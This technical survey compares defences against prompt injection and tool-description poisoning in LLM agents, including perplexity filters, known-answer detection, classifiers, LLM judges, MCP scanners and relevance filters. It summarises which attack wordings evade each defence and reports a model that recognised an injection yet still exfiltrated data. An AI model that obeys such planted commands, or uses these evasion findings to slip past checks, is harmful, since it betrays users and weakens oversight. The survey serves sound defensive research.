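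Well-written, harmless text can also have a high perplexity score. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a 13-billion-parameter model to score several passages written by language models. A repetitive passage and a correct but very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed passage that used the word "carrot" in an unexpected place had the highest. According to the paper, any new word raises perplexity, and the effect is strongest in short sentences, which give the model little context. Tool descriptions are often short and full of product names, abbreviations and technical terms, so legitimate ones can easily score high.

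### Windowed perplexity

Windowed perplexity deals with the dilution problem by calculating a separate perplexity for each short stretch of text and rejecting the whole text if any stretch exceeds the threshold. *SCI-Defense* uses windows of ten tokens that don't overlap. It scores the tokens once with GPT-2, then averages the scores within each window.

In the 40-token example, perplexity is 3.90 over the last ten tokens, 5.77 over the last five and 6.32 over the last four. Smaller windows make the strange token stand out more, but they do the same for every unusual word in a legitimate description. A long description also has many windows, any of which can trigger the filter. Developers then have to accept more false alarms or raise the threshold, which cancels some of the benefit of smaller windows.

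*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) compared whole-text and windowed perplexity on attack prompts that an algorithm had optimised while keeping them readable. It found whole-text perplexity ineffective across six models. Windowed perplexity caught local spikes, but not robustly.

Its own detector uses a cumulative sum, a running total of how far each token's score lies above or below a baseline. The detector resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A run of mildly surprising tokens can therefore trigger the alarm even if no fixed window looks bad enough to do so. With token probabilities as the input, this improved on windows by about 14 points of F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are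 correct. The method still only works if the text contains a suspicious stretch.

### Setting the threshold

Perplexity depends on the scoring model and the kind of text, so no particular value is suspicious in itself, and developers set the threshold from clean examples. In the ToolHijacker paper, Shi and colleagues took 100 clean samples from each tool library, calculated each one's log-perplexity, and set the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate on these samples within a chosen limit, such as 1%.

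With 100 samples and a limit of 1%, the filter can flag at most one of them. The threshold must therefore be above the second-highest score, and it depends largely on the two highest-scoring documents. A different sample of 100 could give a rather different threshold, which probably explains some of the variation in the false-alarm rates that Shi and colleagues measured on the full libraries. These were 1.01% and 0.85% for plain perplexity, but 0% on one library and 2.99% on the other for the windowed version.

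The clean samples also need to resemble the text the filter will check. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), a paper on poisoned documents in question-answering systems, measured the perplexity of clean passages from several collections. The mean was 29.0 in one general collection, with a standard deviation of 101.1, so a few harmless passages must have scored extremely high. In another collection the mean was 13.3. A threshold suited to the first would be far too lenient for the second. A similar problem exists within a single public tool library, which may list a weather service next to a tool for querying protein databases.

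### ToolHijacker: few malicious tools caught

Shi and colleagues tested plain and windowed perplexity on the same two tool libraries and two attack versions they used against StruQ and SecAlign. They set the window to five tokens for MetaTool and ten for ToolBench, to suit the length of the benign documents.

Shi and colleagues have published two sets of results for this paper. The version they posted in April 2025 used seven malicious documents for each library and attack version, while the one they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026 used ten. The table shows how many the detectors missed.

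| Library and attack version | Plain, of 7 | Windowed, of 7 | Plain, of 10 | Windowed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, written by a model | 7 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| MetaTool, adjusted by an algorithm | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| ToolBench, written by a model | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| ToolBench, adjusted by an algorithm | 6 | 5 | 9 | 8 |

The samples are so small that the paper's percentages look more precise than they are. With seven documents, each document accounts for 14 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is 59% to 100% when all seven are missed, and 18% to 90% when four are. The figures can't show, for example, whether windows work better on MetaTool than on ToolBench. The two sets of results also aren't independent, because the attack and the libraries are the same.

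The difference between the two versions of the attack is more convincing, since it appears in both libraries and both sets of results. In the later set, neither detector caught any of the 20 descriptions written by a language model. Of the 20 adjusted by an algorithm, windowed perplexity caught seven and plain perplexity caught three. Shi and colleagues explain that the algorithm changes individual tokens, which can make the text harder to read, while the language model writes whole sentences. They also designed the algorithm to keep perplexity down, which may be why the detectors missed most of the descriptions it adjusted.

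The missed descriptions could also succeed as attacks. On MetaTool, the model-written version succeeded 96.7% of the time against GPT-4o when the only defence was the sandwich already in the selection prompt.

The windowed detector did best on MetaTool's adjusted descriptions. It caught three of seven in the first test, without flagging any of the library's 199 benign tools, and five of ten in the later one. In the same test on ToolBench, it caught only two of 14 malicious documents and flagged roughly 290 of the 9,650 benign ones. Someone would have to check each of those by hand or leave them out of the library. In a real library, where attacks are rarer, an even larger share of the alarms would be false.

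### ToolTweak: manipulated descriptions that look more normal than the originals

ToolHijacker's test shows only how many documents fell on each side of a threshold, while *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores themselves. The attacker in *ToolTweak* is a legitimate tool provider who wants agents to choose its tool over equally capable competitors. A language model repeatedly rewrites the tool's name and description, using statistics on how often agents select it. The test covered ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and email validation, with five real tools for each.

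The rewriting worked better on some agents than on others. Before the attack, agents choosing among five tools picked each about 20% of the time. Afterwards, DeepSeek's model picked the promoted tool 81.6% of the time and Llama 3.1 picked it 34.0%, with four other models in between.

Sneh and colleagues then used a larger version of GPT-2 to score the original descriptions and the manipulated ones from the DeepSeek and Llama attacks. They chose this model partly because none of the attacks had used it, and a model's scores can be misleading for text it generated. The manipulated descriptions had lower perplexity on average than the originals, but the two distributions overlapped almost completely. An upper limit on perplexity would therefore, if anything, have removed more originals than manipulated descriptions.

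A lower limit, which would reject text for being too predictable, would work no better. It would also remove many honest descriptions because of the overlap, and Sneh and colleagues point out that it would punish publishers for writing normally. A publisher whose tool was rejected would have to make its description less clear to get it accepted.

Length was more useful. The manipulated descriptions were typically much longer than the originals, and when the team plotted length against perplexity, the two kinds formed mostly separate clusters. They suggest that a simple classifier using both measures could filter out manipulative tools, but they didn't build one. The paper's abstract lists perplexity filtering among the defences that reduce the attack's effect, which seems inconsistent with this experiment. The experiment compared scores and found a simple perplexity threshold ineffective,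 and the paper reports no test of agents with such a filter in place.

The clusters may not stay separate. People wrote the originals and a model wrote the manipulated versions, so the classifier might learn to recognise a model's writing rather than manipulation. Sneh and colleagues similarly expect more powerful classifiers to amount to detectors of AI-written text, with the known weaknesses of such detectors. Many honest developers now have a model write their documentation, and such a filter would flag it too. Publishers also have full control over length.

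### Why fluent poison passes

Both results follow from what perplexity measures. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability. Another model trained on similar text will usually assign them high probability too, so the perplexity is low. People write less predictably, using jargon, leaving out words and making typing errors, all of which raise perplexity. An attacker who asks a model to write a clear description therefore gets low-perplexity text without aiming for it.

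*Beyond Explicit Refusals* found the same pattern in poisoned documents. In the general collection, clean passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0, while poisoned ones averaged 12.2 with a standard deviation of only 2.1. The paper measures how well perplexity separates the two groups by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC was 0.548 in this collection and 0.760 in a second one, where the groups still overlapped heavily.

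In a third collection, of financial texts, the poisoned documents were more fluent than the clean ones, and a filter for high perplexity missed every attack. Filtering for low perplexity instead would have removed the most reliable legitimate passages. Llama-2-7B scored the documents and was one of three models used to generate the poisoned ones, so their scores may be somewhat lower than another model's would be. That wouldn't explain ToolTweak's results, because the scoring model wasn't used in that attack.

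Perplexity doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so a fraudulent login address in an implicit poison scores about the same as a genuine one. Explicit poison can also pass the threshold, because a command in plain English is as fluent as any other sentence.

The same difficulty arises in long-term memory. *Agent Security Bench* and other tests have tried perplexity filters on stored memories, but the agent may have reworded the attacker's text in fluent prose before storing it.

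### An audit in which the detector never fired

The most recent large test of a perplexity detector concerns jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, rather than poisoned tools. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) audited six defences on open-weight models, using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub. The prompts were ordinary readable text, such as role-play scenarios and hypothetical stories. The perplexity detector used a sliding window of ten tokens.

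The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded. A separate heuristic based on token ratios filtered another 803 records, so this result applies only to the perplexity score. Pratap and colleagues report that the prompts scored at or below the range of harmless text, and conclude that no threshold would catch them without rejecting most legitimate requests.

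The figure of 3,000 overstates the size of the test because it comes from running 100 prompts on six models at five threshold settings. The detector measures only the prompt's perplexity, which is the same whichever model receives the prompt. A prompt that stays below the strictest threshold also stays below the other four. The audit is therefore a test of 100 texts, though zero detections out of 100 is still a clear result.

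The result is also representative of the attacks people actually use, because Pratap and colleagues took prompts already in circulation and didn't adapt them to get past any defence. In tool poisoning, the attacker writes a description rather than a request, and nobody has run a comparable audit on a large collection of poisoned descriptions. But the prompts passed because they were fluent, and poisoned descriptions usually are too.

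### What the method still catches

Perplexity filters were built to catch attacks that look like noise. The standard example is GCG, the automated search that often defeated StruQ. It often produces jumbled word fragments and punctuation. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas tested perplexity filtering on such strings in 2023. According to Pratap and colleagues, nearly 90% of the GCG strings in that study had a perplexity above 1,000, and the best threshold was near that value.

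Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that the method fails on prompts written by people. They also found that a threshold alone flagged too many harmless prompts, so they added a classifier that used both perplexity and length. Two years later, the same two measures separated ToolTweak's manipulated descriptions from unmanipulated ones, although in that case the manipulated text was more predictable.

A test from October 2026 shows that perplexity filters still stop the crudest strings but catch fewer attacks as the wording becomes more natural. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) set a filter's threshold using 735 real user prompts and measured perplexity per character instead of per token. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the filter flagged every successful attack prompt made from near-random strings. It still caught two thirds of the successful prompts that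 a language model had made more natural. These attacks were typed in as prompts, so the figures may not carry over to poisoned tool descriptions.

A developer might reasonably keep a perplexity filter for the narrower job of catching garbled strings. *SCI-Defense* uses one alongside a language model that checks for manipulative persuasion. Garbled strings contain no persuasion, so the perplexity filter can catch attacks that the more sophisticated detector would miss. The filter takes so little compute that it is worth having even if it rarely catches anything. It also forces attackers to write readable text, which a detector that considers meaning can then examine.

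## Detectors that look for hidden instructions

Perplexity filters let fluent commands through, so several other detectors look for the command itself. Known-answer detection tests whether a text can distract a model from a simple task. Trained classifiers score a text by its resemblance to past injections, LLM judges answer a direct question about the text, and description scanners check tool descriptions before installation. All of these methods rely on the poison containing a recognisable instruction. Explicit poison does contain one, but results vary widely even then.

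### Known-answer detection

In known-answer detection, the software gives a language model a small task with a known answer and attaches the suspect text. Shi and colleagues, who tried the method on ToolHijacker's malicious tools, told the model to repeat "Hello World!" once and ignore the text that followed, which was a tool document. If the reply contained the phrase, the document passed. If the phrase was missing, the detector assumed that an instruction in the document had taken over, and flagged it. In symbols, the rule is

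$$\text{flag } x \quad\text{if}\quad k \notin f(s \oplus x),$$

where $x$ is the suspect text, $s$ is the test instruction, $k$ is the phrase the model should repeat, $f$ is the model's reply, and $\oplus$ means placing one text after another.

The method needs no examples of past attacks or list of suspicious phrases, but it does need a model that readily follows injected instructions. Making a model more robust therefore makes it a worse detector, because a model that reliably ignored planted commands would repeat the phrase every time and pass every document.

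Shi and colleagues tested known-answer detection on the 28 malicious documents from their first perplexity test, seven for each library and attack version, and it missed all of them. It flagged none of MetaTool's benign tools and 0.01% of ToolBench's (about one tool), so a detector that passed everything would have scored almost the same. It failed for the same reason as StruQ and SecAlign. The descriptions contain no instruction unrelated to the user's task, so they don't stop the model from repeating the detector's test phrase.

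### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples of clean and injected text, then gives each new text a score. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier with 86 million parameters, fewer than the GPT-2 model used for perplexity checks. *RAISED* describes how an agent can use it. The software passes each new tool response to the classifier separately. If the safety score is below 0.5, the software replaces the whole response with a notice that the data was omitted. Otherwise the response goes through unchanged.

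If the classifier raises a false alarm in this set-up, the agent loses the whole response, including any invoice or search result it needed. Like spotlighting, the set-up covers only tool responses, so a developer would have to send tool descriptions through the classifier separately to check them.

DataSentinel, a 2025 detector, fine-tunes the model that performs the repetition task in known-answer detection. It uses adversarial training, in which one side searches for injected text that leaves the known answer intact and the other adjusts the model so that such text disrupts the answer. This makes the model easily distracted, as the method requires, but the detector still looks for a command that competes with the test instruction.

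*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating tool descriptions from code, reports that DataSentinel failed against ToolHijacker. The first version of the ToolHijacker paper (Shi and colleagues) didn't include DataSentinel, but the abstract of the August 2025 revision lists it among the defences tested and calls them all insufficient.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model used to check suspect text. The software sends it the text with a question, such as whether the text contains a prompt injection, and acts on the answer. PromptArmor, one such defence, also asks the model to remove the injected instructions so that the agent can use the rest. A judge needs no training, and a developer can change what it looks for by editing the question.

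*Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) compared judges with DataSentinel on 503 tool descriptions. Of these, 126 were clean and 377 contained planted commands from earlier injection benchmarks. Some commands stood alone, and others followed a phrase meant to make the model switch tasks. The commands were explicit, which should have made them easier to detect.

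| Detector | Poisoned descriptions missed | Clean descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel, large | 75.1% | 0.8% |
| DataSentinel, small | 65.3% | 14.3% |
| PromptArmor | 60.7% | 1.6% |
| Simple LLM judge (Qwen3-8B) | 0.0% | 91.3% |

The simple judge missed no poisoned descriptions because it flagged almost everything, including 115 of the 126 clean tools. Its accuracy was 77.1%, but flagging every description would have scored 75%, since three quarters of them were poisoned. PromptArmor missed 229 of the 377 poisoned descriptions, and a perplexity filter in the same study missed all of them.

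Song and colleagues attribute DataSentinel's misses to poison that blends into a tool's usage instructions and doesn't try to override the repetition task. Conditional commands may also contribute to the misses. Explicit poison often tells the agent to do something before it uses a certain tool, but a model that is only repeating a phrase isn't about to use a tool, so the command doesn't apply.

Judges are also vulnerable because they have to read the attacker's text. Song and colleagues' own detector asks a model to compare each tool's description with its code. Two poisoned descriptions partly hijacked the model, and it failed to return a usable verdict. Developers can handle this safely by rejecting any tool for which the judge gives no clear answer.

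### Eight defences on four small models

Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026), in *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, tested detectors alongside several other kinds of defence. Their agents ran on four open models: Llama-3.2 3B, from 2024, and Qwen3 8B, Granite 3.2 8B and Granite 3.3 8B, all from 2025. Each agent had to choose the right tool from a list and fill in its inputs correctly for 172 requests from a standard tool-calling benchmark. The agents also saw each tool's code, which is unusual, but the team argues that a company might well provide it for tools that are open-source or its own.

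The goal of every attack was to make the agent call a planted tool whose code would delete a database table. Direct prompt injection puts the command in the user's request. Simple tool poisoning adds a command to the end of every tool description. In renaming tool poisoning, the descriptions point the agent to a variable in the tools' code, which contains a second command.

Four of the defences don't try to detect commands in text:

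- Cosine similarity uses an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to keep only the tool closest to the request.
- Tool obfuscation replaces the names of functions and variables in the code, so that they can no longer carry a message.
- Description rewriting discards the publisher's description and has a model write a new one from the code.
- Watermarking adds a code to the name of each legitimate tool, computed with a secret key, and the software rejects any call to a tool without a valid code.

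The table gives percentages for Qwen3, Llama-3.2, Granite 3.2 and Granite 3.3, in that order. The last three columns are attack success rates.

| Defence | Clean tasks correct | Direct injection | Simple poisoning | Renaming poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 / 66 / 84 / 78 | 94 / 58 / 56 / 0 | 95 / 23 / 12 / 51 | 74 / 2 / 1 / 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 86 / 45 / 76 / 74 | 99 / 40 / 69 / 9 | 21 / 13 / 64 / 99 | 1 / 1 / 0 / 0 |
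| Tool obfuscation | 92 / 48 / 84 / 80 | 87 / 87 / 55 / 0 | 94 / 38 / 28 / 19 | 35 / 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Description rewriting | 91 / 55 / 82 / 80 | 94 / 57 / 62 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Watermarking | 90 / 59 / 84 / 81 | 92 / 53 / 47 / 0 | 95 / 20 / 6 / 56 | 63 / 2 / 1 / 0 |

Rewriting stopped both kinds of tool poisoning completely, because the attacker's description never reached the agent. On clean tasks, three of the models performed almost as well as before, but Llama lost 11 points. Cosine similarity was inconsistent, cutting the success rate of simple poisoning from 95% to 21% on Qwen3 but raising it from 51% to 99% on Granite 3.3. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, likewise concludes that simple guardrails can be counterproductive.

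The watermarking figures look bad because they count the calls that agents attempted. The planted tool had no valid code, so the software could catch every call to it before the tool ran. On clean tasks, the software also rejected 50% of Llama's calls, because Llama couldn't copy the codes exactly, and 1% to 3% of the other models' calls. Watermarking suits this attack particularly well because the harm comes from a tool that doesn't belong on the list. In *MCPTox*, the poison makes a legitimate tool do the harm, so the call would carry a valid code and go through.

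The other four defences are detectors built on Granite Guardian, a small IBM model trained to recognise risky content. Two look for signs of a jailbreak, one in the user's request and one in the tools. The third checks whether the agent's answer is consistent with the request, and the fourth checks whether the available tools are consistent with it. Where the four agents' results differ, the table gives the range.

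| Detector | Clean tasks flagged | Direct injection caught | Simple poisoning caught | Renaming poisoning caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in request | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak in tools | 22% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Request and answer | 11–13% | 41–93% | 17–23% | 8–76% |
| Request and tools | 47% | 100% | 43% | 40% |

The tool detector caught every poisoned case, the best result for any detector of explicit poison in these studies. However, Dolcetti and colleagues added the same command to every description, so the 172 tasks tested only one wording, an obvious one that told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. The detector also flagged 22% of clean tasks, or about 38 of the 172. If every flagged task had been blocked, and the detector had been equally likely to flag tasks the agent got right and wrong, Qwen3's accuracy on clean tasks would have fallen from 92%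 to about 72%.

The tool detector's 22% for direct injection is just its usual false alarm rate, since the tools in that attack were clean apart from the planted one. The check that compares the request with the tools flagged poisoned tasks slightly less often than clean ones, so its alarms did not help identify tool poisoning. The check that compares the request with the answer caught every successful renaming attack, but only 5% to 19% of the successful simple ones.

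Dolcetti and colleagues conclude that LLM guardians don't yet seem viable, because each one either covers too few attacks or raises too many false alarms. They recommend training specialised models on tool-calling data. A larger judge might do better than Granite Guardian, which is a small model, but Song and colleagues' results suggest that false alarms are not limited to Granite Guardian.

### Scanning descriptions before installation

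*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a directory that listed more than 20,000 third-party MCP servers in mid-2026. Few users will read the descriptions of the tools they install, so several companies offer scanners that do it for them. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan inspects an agent's settings and tool descriptions for injections, poisoning and changes to approved tools. Cisco's MCP Scanner combines pattern rules, an LLM judge and the company's own heuristics. Pattern rules search for fixed forms of text, such as a command followed by a web address.

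Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured how well detection by patterns alone works. Most of their study, published in November, is about the software frameworks developers use to build agents. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 11 frameworks and one direct connection to the model. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a result. In 12.1% of these successes, the planted secret reached the researchers' test server. In the rest, the agent made the attacker's call or contacted the server, but the secret didn't arrive.

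None of the frameworks inspected tool descriptions, and the choice of framework usually made little difference. Nine of the 12 set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, only because it does not allow two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios.

Shaikh and Montaruli then built the kind of scanner a framework could include. It checks for instruction patterns, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions in their scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten public MCP servers.

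| Check | Attack scenarios rejected, of 45 | Honest descriptions flagged, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| Length over 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

The instruction patterns caught every attack that was detected. Length had separated ToolTweak's manipulated descriptions from the originals, but here it caught no additional attacks and flagged more honest descriptions than attacks. The encoding check looked for two common encodings, but the attacks used a different one.

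Some of the 25 missed scenarios placed their poison outside the description, such as in a tool's output, so no description scanner could have caught them. Others worded the instruction as a company policy, built it around a file path or wrote it in another language. Among the missed attacks, poison in Chinese or German that claimed to be a compliance requirement succeeded 66.0% of the time across the study, and a scenario that the paper classes as parameter binding succeeded 51.9% of the time. The scanner also missed text hidden in invisible characters, but attacks that the paper classes as Unicode encoding never succeeded in 209 runs.

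A scanner that uses a language model can recognise meanings that fixed patterns miss, but rewording still often defeats it. *MCP-ITP* (2026) tested an open-source scanner called AI-Infra-Guard and a second LLM-based detector called Oracle, both running on o1-mini, a model from 2024. AI-Infra-Guard detected 17.2% of the hand-written poisoned tools from *MCPTox*, and Oracle detected 77.4%. When a language model rewrote the poisoned text to be effective and hard to detect, the rates fell to 1.0% and 31.4%. The paper also reports that detection improves when the detector uses a stronger model, so these figures may understate what a current model could do.

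A scan before installation also covers only the text that the server supplied at the time. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend storing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each tool description and comparing it whenever the server sends its list of tools again. This would expose the rug pull described by Invariant Labs without any need to judge the wording, but a user would still have to decide whether a change was harmless.

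Other attacks change what the tool does without changing its description. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) tested scanners and LLM judges on malicious tools whose descriptions, code annotations and outputs matched those of the legitimate originals. None had an F1 score above 0.051 out of 1. A better text detector would not have helped, because the text contained no sign of the attack.

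### Honest descriptions give instructions too

The detectors in these tests raise false alarms because honest tool descriptions also contain instructions. Of the nine honest descriptions that Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner flagged, six named another tool on the same server, for example to recommend a newer file-reading tool. An attacker trying to redirect an agent from one tool to another may use nearly the same sentence.

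LLM judges also flag tools that are powerful but not malicious. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) ran Cisco's scanner on 130 servers with no known flaws of the type it was studying, and the scanner flagged 32 (24.6%). The paper attributes this to the scanner's LLM judge, which reasoned from the descriptions and labelled tools unsafe because they could do powerful things. An accurate description of a tool that deletes files or runs commands will sound dangerous. (The scanner also missed 73.1% of servers with vulnerable code, but that is a different problem from poisoned descriptions, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the scanner detects them.) In *MalTool* (2026), a study of tools with malicious code, two of the researchers inspected 200 real-world tools that a combination of scanners had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any of them.

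Stricter settings don't solve this, because the descriptions of clean tools also contain instructions. The strict Qwen3 judge flagged 91.3% of clean tools for such instructions, while the more lenient PromptArmor passed most of the poisoned tools because their commands resembled ordinary instructions. A detector also needs information about whether an instruction is legitimate, which may depend on the tool's code, the publisher or what the user wants.

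Implicit poisoning leaves detectors without even weak evidence. Ye and colleagues give a real example involving two MCP servers that look up programming documentation, Context7 and exa-mcp-server. The description of exa's tool praises the quality and freshness of its results and strongly encourages agents to use it for any task involving code. Ye and colleagues found that an agent might choose it even when the user had asked for Context7. They class this as implicit poisoning, but a detector that flagged it would also have to flag a lot of ordinary advertising. A detector that reads only the description also can't tell that the agent ignored the user's request.

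### When a detector is worth running

The case for these detectors is that they add little overhead and target the kind of attacks that people carry out. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner needs no language model, and the frameworks they tested request the list of tools at most once per session, so checking it adds a negligible delay. The SANDWORM_MODE malware and the promotional prompts that Microsoft found both used explicit instructions. An attacker can avoid a pattern scanner by rewording a description, but many won't bother while most agents have no scanner.

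It isn't clear who would run such a detector. Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations in five disclosures, and the organisations rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on tool descriptions exactly as it receives them. The MCP project said protection against rug pulls should come from reviewing tool calls in the host application. The company behind the Haystack framework expects users to vet third-party servers themselves.

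How much a detector adds also depends on the model behind the agent. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 fell for the attacks in two of 465 runs, while Amazon Nova Pro did so in 245 of 493. A scanner that removed the most direct attacks could considerably help an agent running Nova Pro but would add almost nothing for one running Claude Fable 5. The scenarios came from published techniques, so a model's low rate may partly reflect training on similar attacks, and newly worded attacks might succeed more often.

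Even a strong model may benefit from a separate check, because it can detect an attack and still carry it out. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway. If a separate judge had flagged the same text, the software could have removed the tool before the agent acted.

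## Filters that check whether a tool fits the task

Some semantic filters check only whether a tool is relevant to the user's request, not whether it looks malicious. If a user wants a weather forecast, the agent doesn't need to see a tool for backing up bank accounts, whatever the tool's description contains.

A filter that checks whether a tool fits the task can miss a malicious tool that does fit. It can also act too late, after an irrelevant tool's description has already changed the agent's plan. Developers can reduce this early influence by filtering before the agent starts planning, but that doesn't help when the malicious tool is relevant.

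### Measuring relevance

The cheapest method is to turn the user's request and the tool description into vectors with an embedding model and measure the angle between them. For a request vector $\mathbf{q}$ and a description vector $\mathbf{d}$, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}.$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but this invented example uses two. Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Oslo tomorrow, and the embedding model turns this into the vector (4, 3).

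| Tool | Vector | Similarity to request |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast tool, plain description | (12, 5) | 0.97 |
| Forecast tool, technical description | (5, 12) | 0.86 |
| Flight tracker | (0, 5) | 0.60 |
| Recipe finder | (−3, 4) | 0.00 |

For the first tool, the dot product is 4 × 12 + 3 × 5 = 63 and the vectors have lengths 5 and 13, so the similarity is 63/65, or 0.97. A filter with a cut-off of 0.8 would keep both forecast tools. A filter that kept only the closest match would drop the second because its description is worded less like the request, even though the tool may be just as accurate.

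The other method is to ask a language model whether each tool serves the request. This takes more compute, but a model can work out indirect needs. For example, paying a supplier's latest invoice may require opening the mailbox, but a cosine filter could easily drop the email tool because the request doesn't mention email.

### Why malicious tools pass

Agents with large tool libraries already check relevance, because the retriever keeps only the $k$ descriptions closest to the request. The ToolHijacker experiments, where $k$ was normally 5, measured how often a malicious tool passes this check. In the runs with StruQ and SecAlign, Shi and colleagues found that the malicious document reached the shortlist for every request on MetaTool. On ToolBench, where it competed with 9,650 benign tools for five places, it reached the shortlist for 95.14% of requests when a language model had written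 it and 97.29% when an algorithm had adjusted it.

On one MetaTool task, the malicious tool reached the shortlist every time with each of four retrievers, and replacing cosine similarity with another common measure made no difference. When the shortlist had room for only one tool, it was still the malicious one 89% of the time, so a stricter filter would usually have removed the legitimate tools instead.

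This happens because the score reflects what a text is about, and a tool's description is about the same capability as a request for that kind of tool. Any clear description of a weather tool will be similar to a question about the weather, whether the tool is legitimate or malicious.

A filter could instead reject tool descriptions that match a request suspiciously well. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this approach on poisoned medical records, along with a minimum similarity score and a check for outliers. None of these filters stopped the attack, because the poisoned records looked like typical relevant ones. With tools, an upper limit on similarity would also penalise honest publishers who describe their tools clearly.

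Adding a reranker, a model that reads the request and the document together instead of comparing separate vectors, helps a little. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a reranker cut the rate at which poisoned documents reached the top ten results from 84.6% to 73.2%, and larger rerankers cut it to about 68%.

Checking relevance does keep out cruder attacks on tool selection. Shi and colleagues also tested five older, hand-written injections made up of commands unrelated to the user's task. On GPT-4o, the most successful worked 32.14% of the time on MetaTool, compared with about 96% for the model-written version of ToolHijacker. Shi and colleagues attribute the low rates to the retriever, which rarely shortlisted these tool descriptions.

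### Asking a model which tools the task needs

*AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, tested a simple tool filter based on a language model. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model picks the tools that the task requires, and the software hides the rest. For a request to summarise emails, the model may keep only the tool that reads them. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the agent can't do so because it has no tool for sending mail.

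On GPT-4o, the filter lowered the attack success rate from about 48% to 7.5%. It worked well because many of the benchmark's user tasks only require reading information, whereas the attacks usually require sending or changing something. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The filter also works poorly when the result of one tool call determines which tool the agent needs next, as in a request to complete everything on a to-do list.

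Later papers report different effects of the filter on ordinary work. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 69.7% of clean tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it. *NOMOS* (2026) reran the filter on a single AgentDojo suite, where completion fell from 79.2% to 58.3% and 11.8% of attacks still succeeded. *NOMOS* attributes the loss to the filter choosing tools once for the whole task, which removes some tools the agent later needs. Its estimate comes from only 16 tasks, each run three times, but a 20.8-point loss is large enough to take seriously.

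*VeriGrey* (2026) added the filter to Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The filter stopped many attacks, and the agent still produced a patch every time, though not necessarily a correct one. *VeriGrey* describes the filter as a partial fix.

AgentDojo's attacks arrive in tool outputs, so the tool descriptions contained no attacker text when the model chose the tools. If an attacker has written some of the descriptions, the filter has to choose tools based partly on the attacker's text.

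### Five defences against poisoned descriptions

Shi, Wang and colleagues tested this case in the 2026 paper that introduced Tool-Guard. They ran five existing defences on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 76 tools, with GPT-4o as the planner. To the descriptions of tools that agents rarely use, they added explicit commands to take an extra step with a more sensitive tool, such as sending money. They report that about 40% of the tools were poisoned, although their counts for individual suites, such as 12 of 24 travel tools, add up to slightly more.

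The tool filter removed tools whose descriptions didn't match the user's task. Two of the other defences changed only the prompt. One repeated the user's request after each tool call, and the other added a warning to the system prompt. The remaining two, DRIFT and Progent, generated security rules for the task and used them to restrict the agent's tool calls.

| Defence | Attack success, without → with | Residual share | Clean tasks completed, without → with |
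|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | 42.27% → 10.31% | 24% | 78.35% → 69.07% |
| Warning in system prompt | 42.27% → 19.59% | 46% | 80.41% → 76.29% |
| Progent | 31.96% → 19.59% | 61% | 73.20% → 43.30% |
| Repeated request | 39.18% → 43.30% | 111% | 76.29% → 85.57% |
| DRIFT | 20.62% → 24.74% | 120% | 76.29% → 68.04% |

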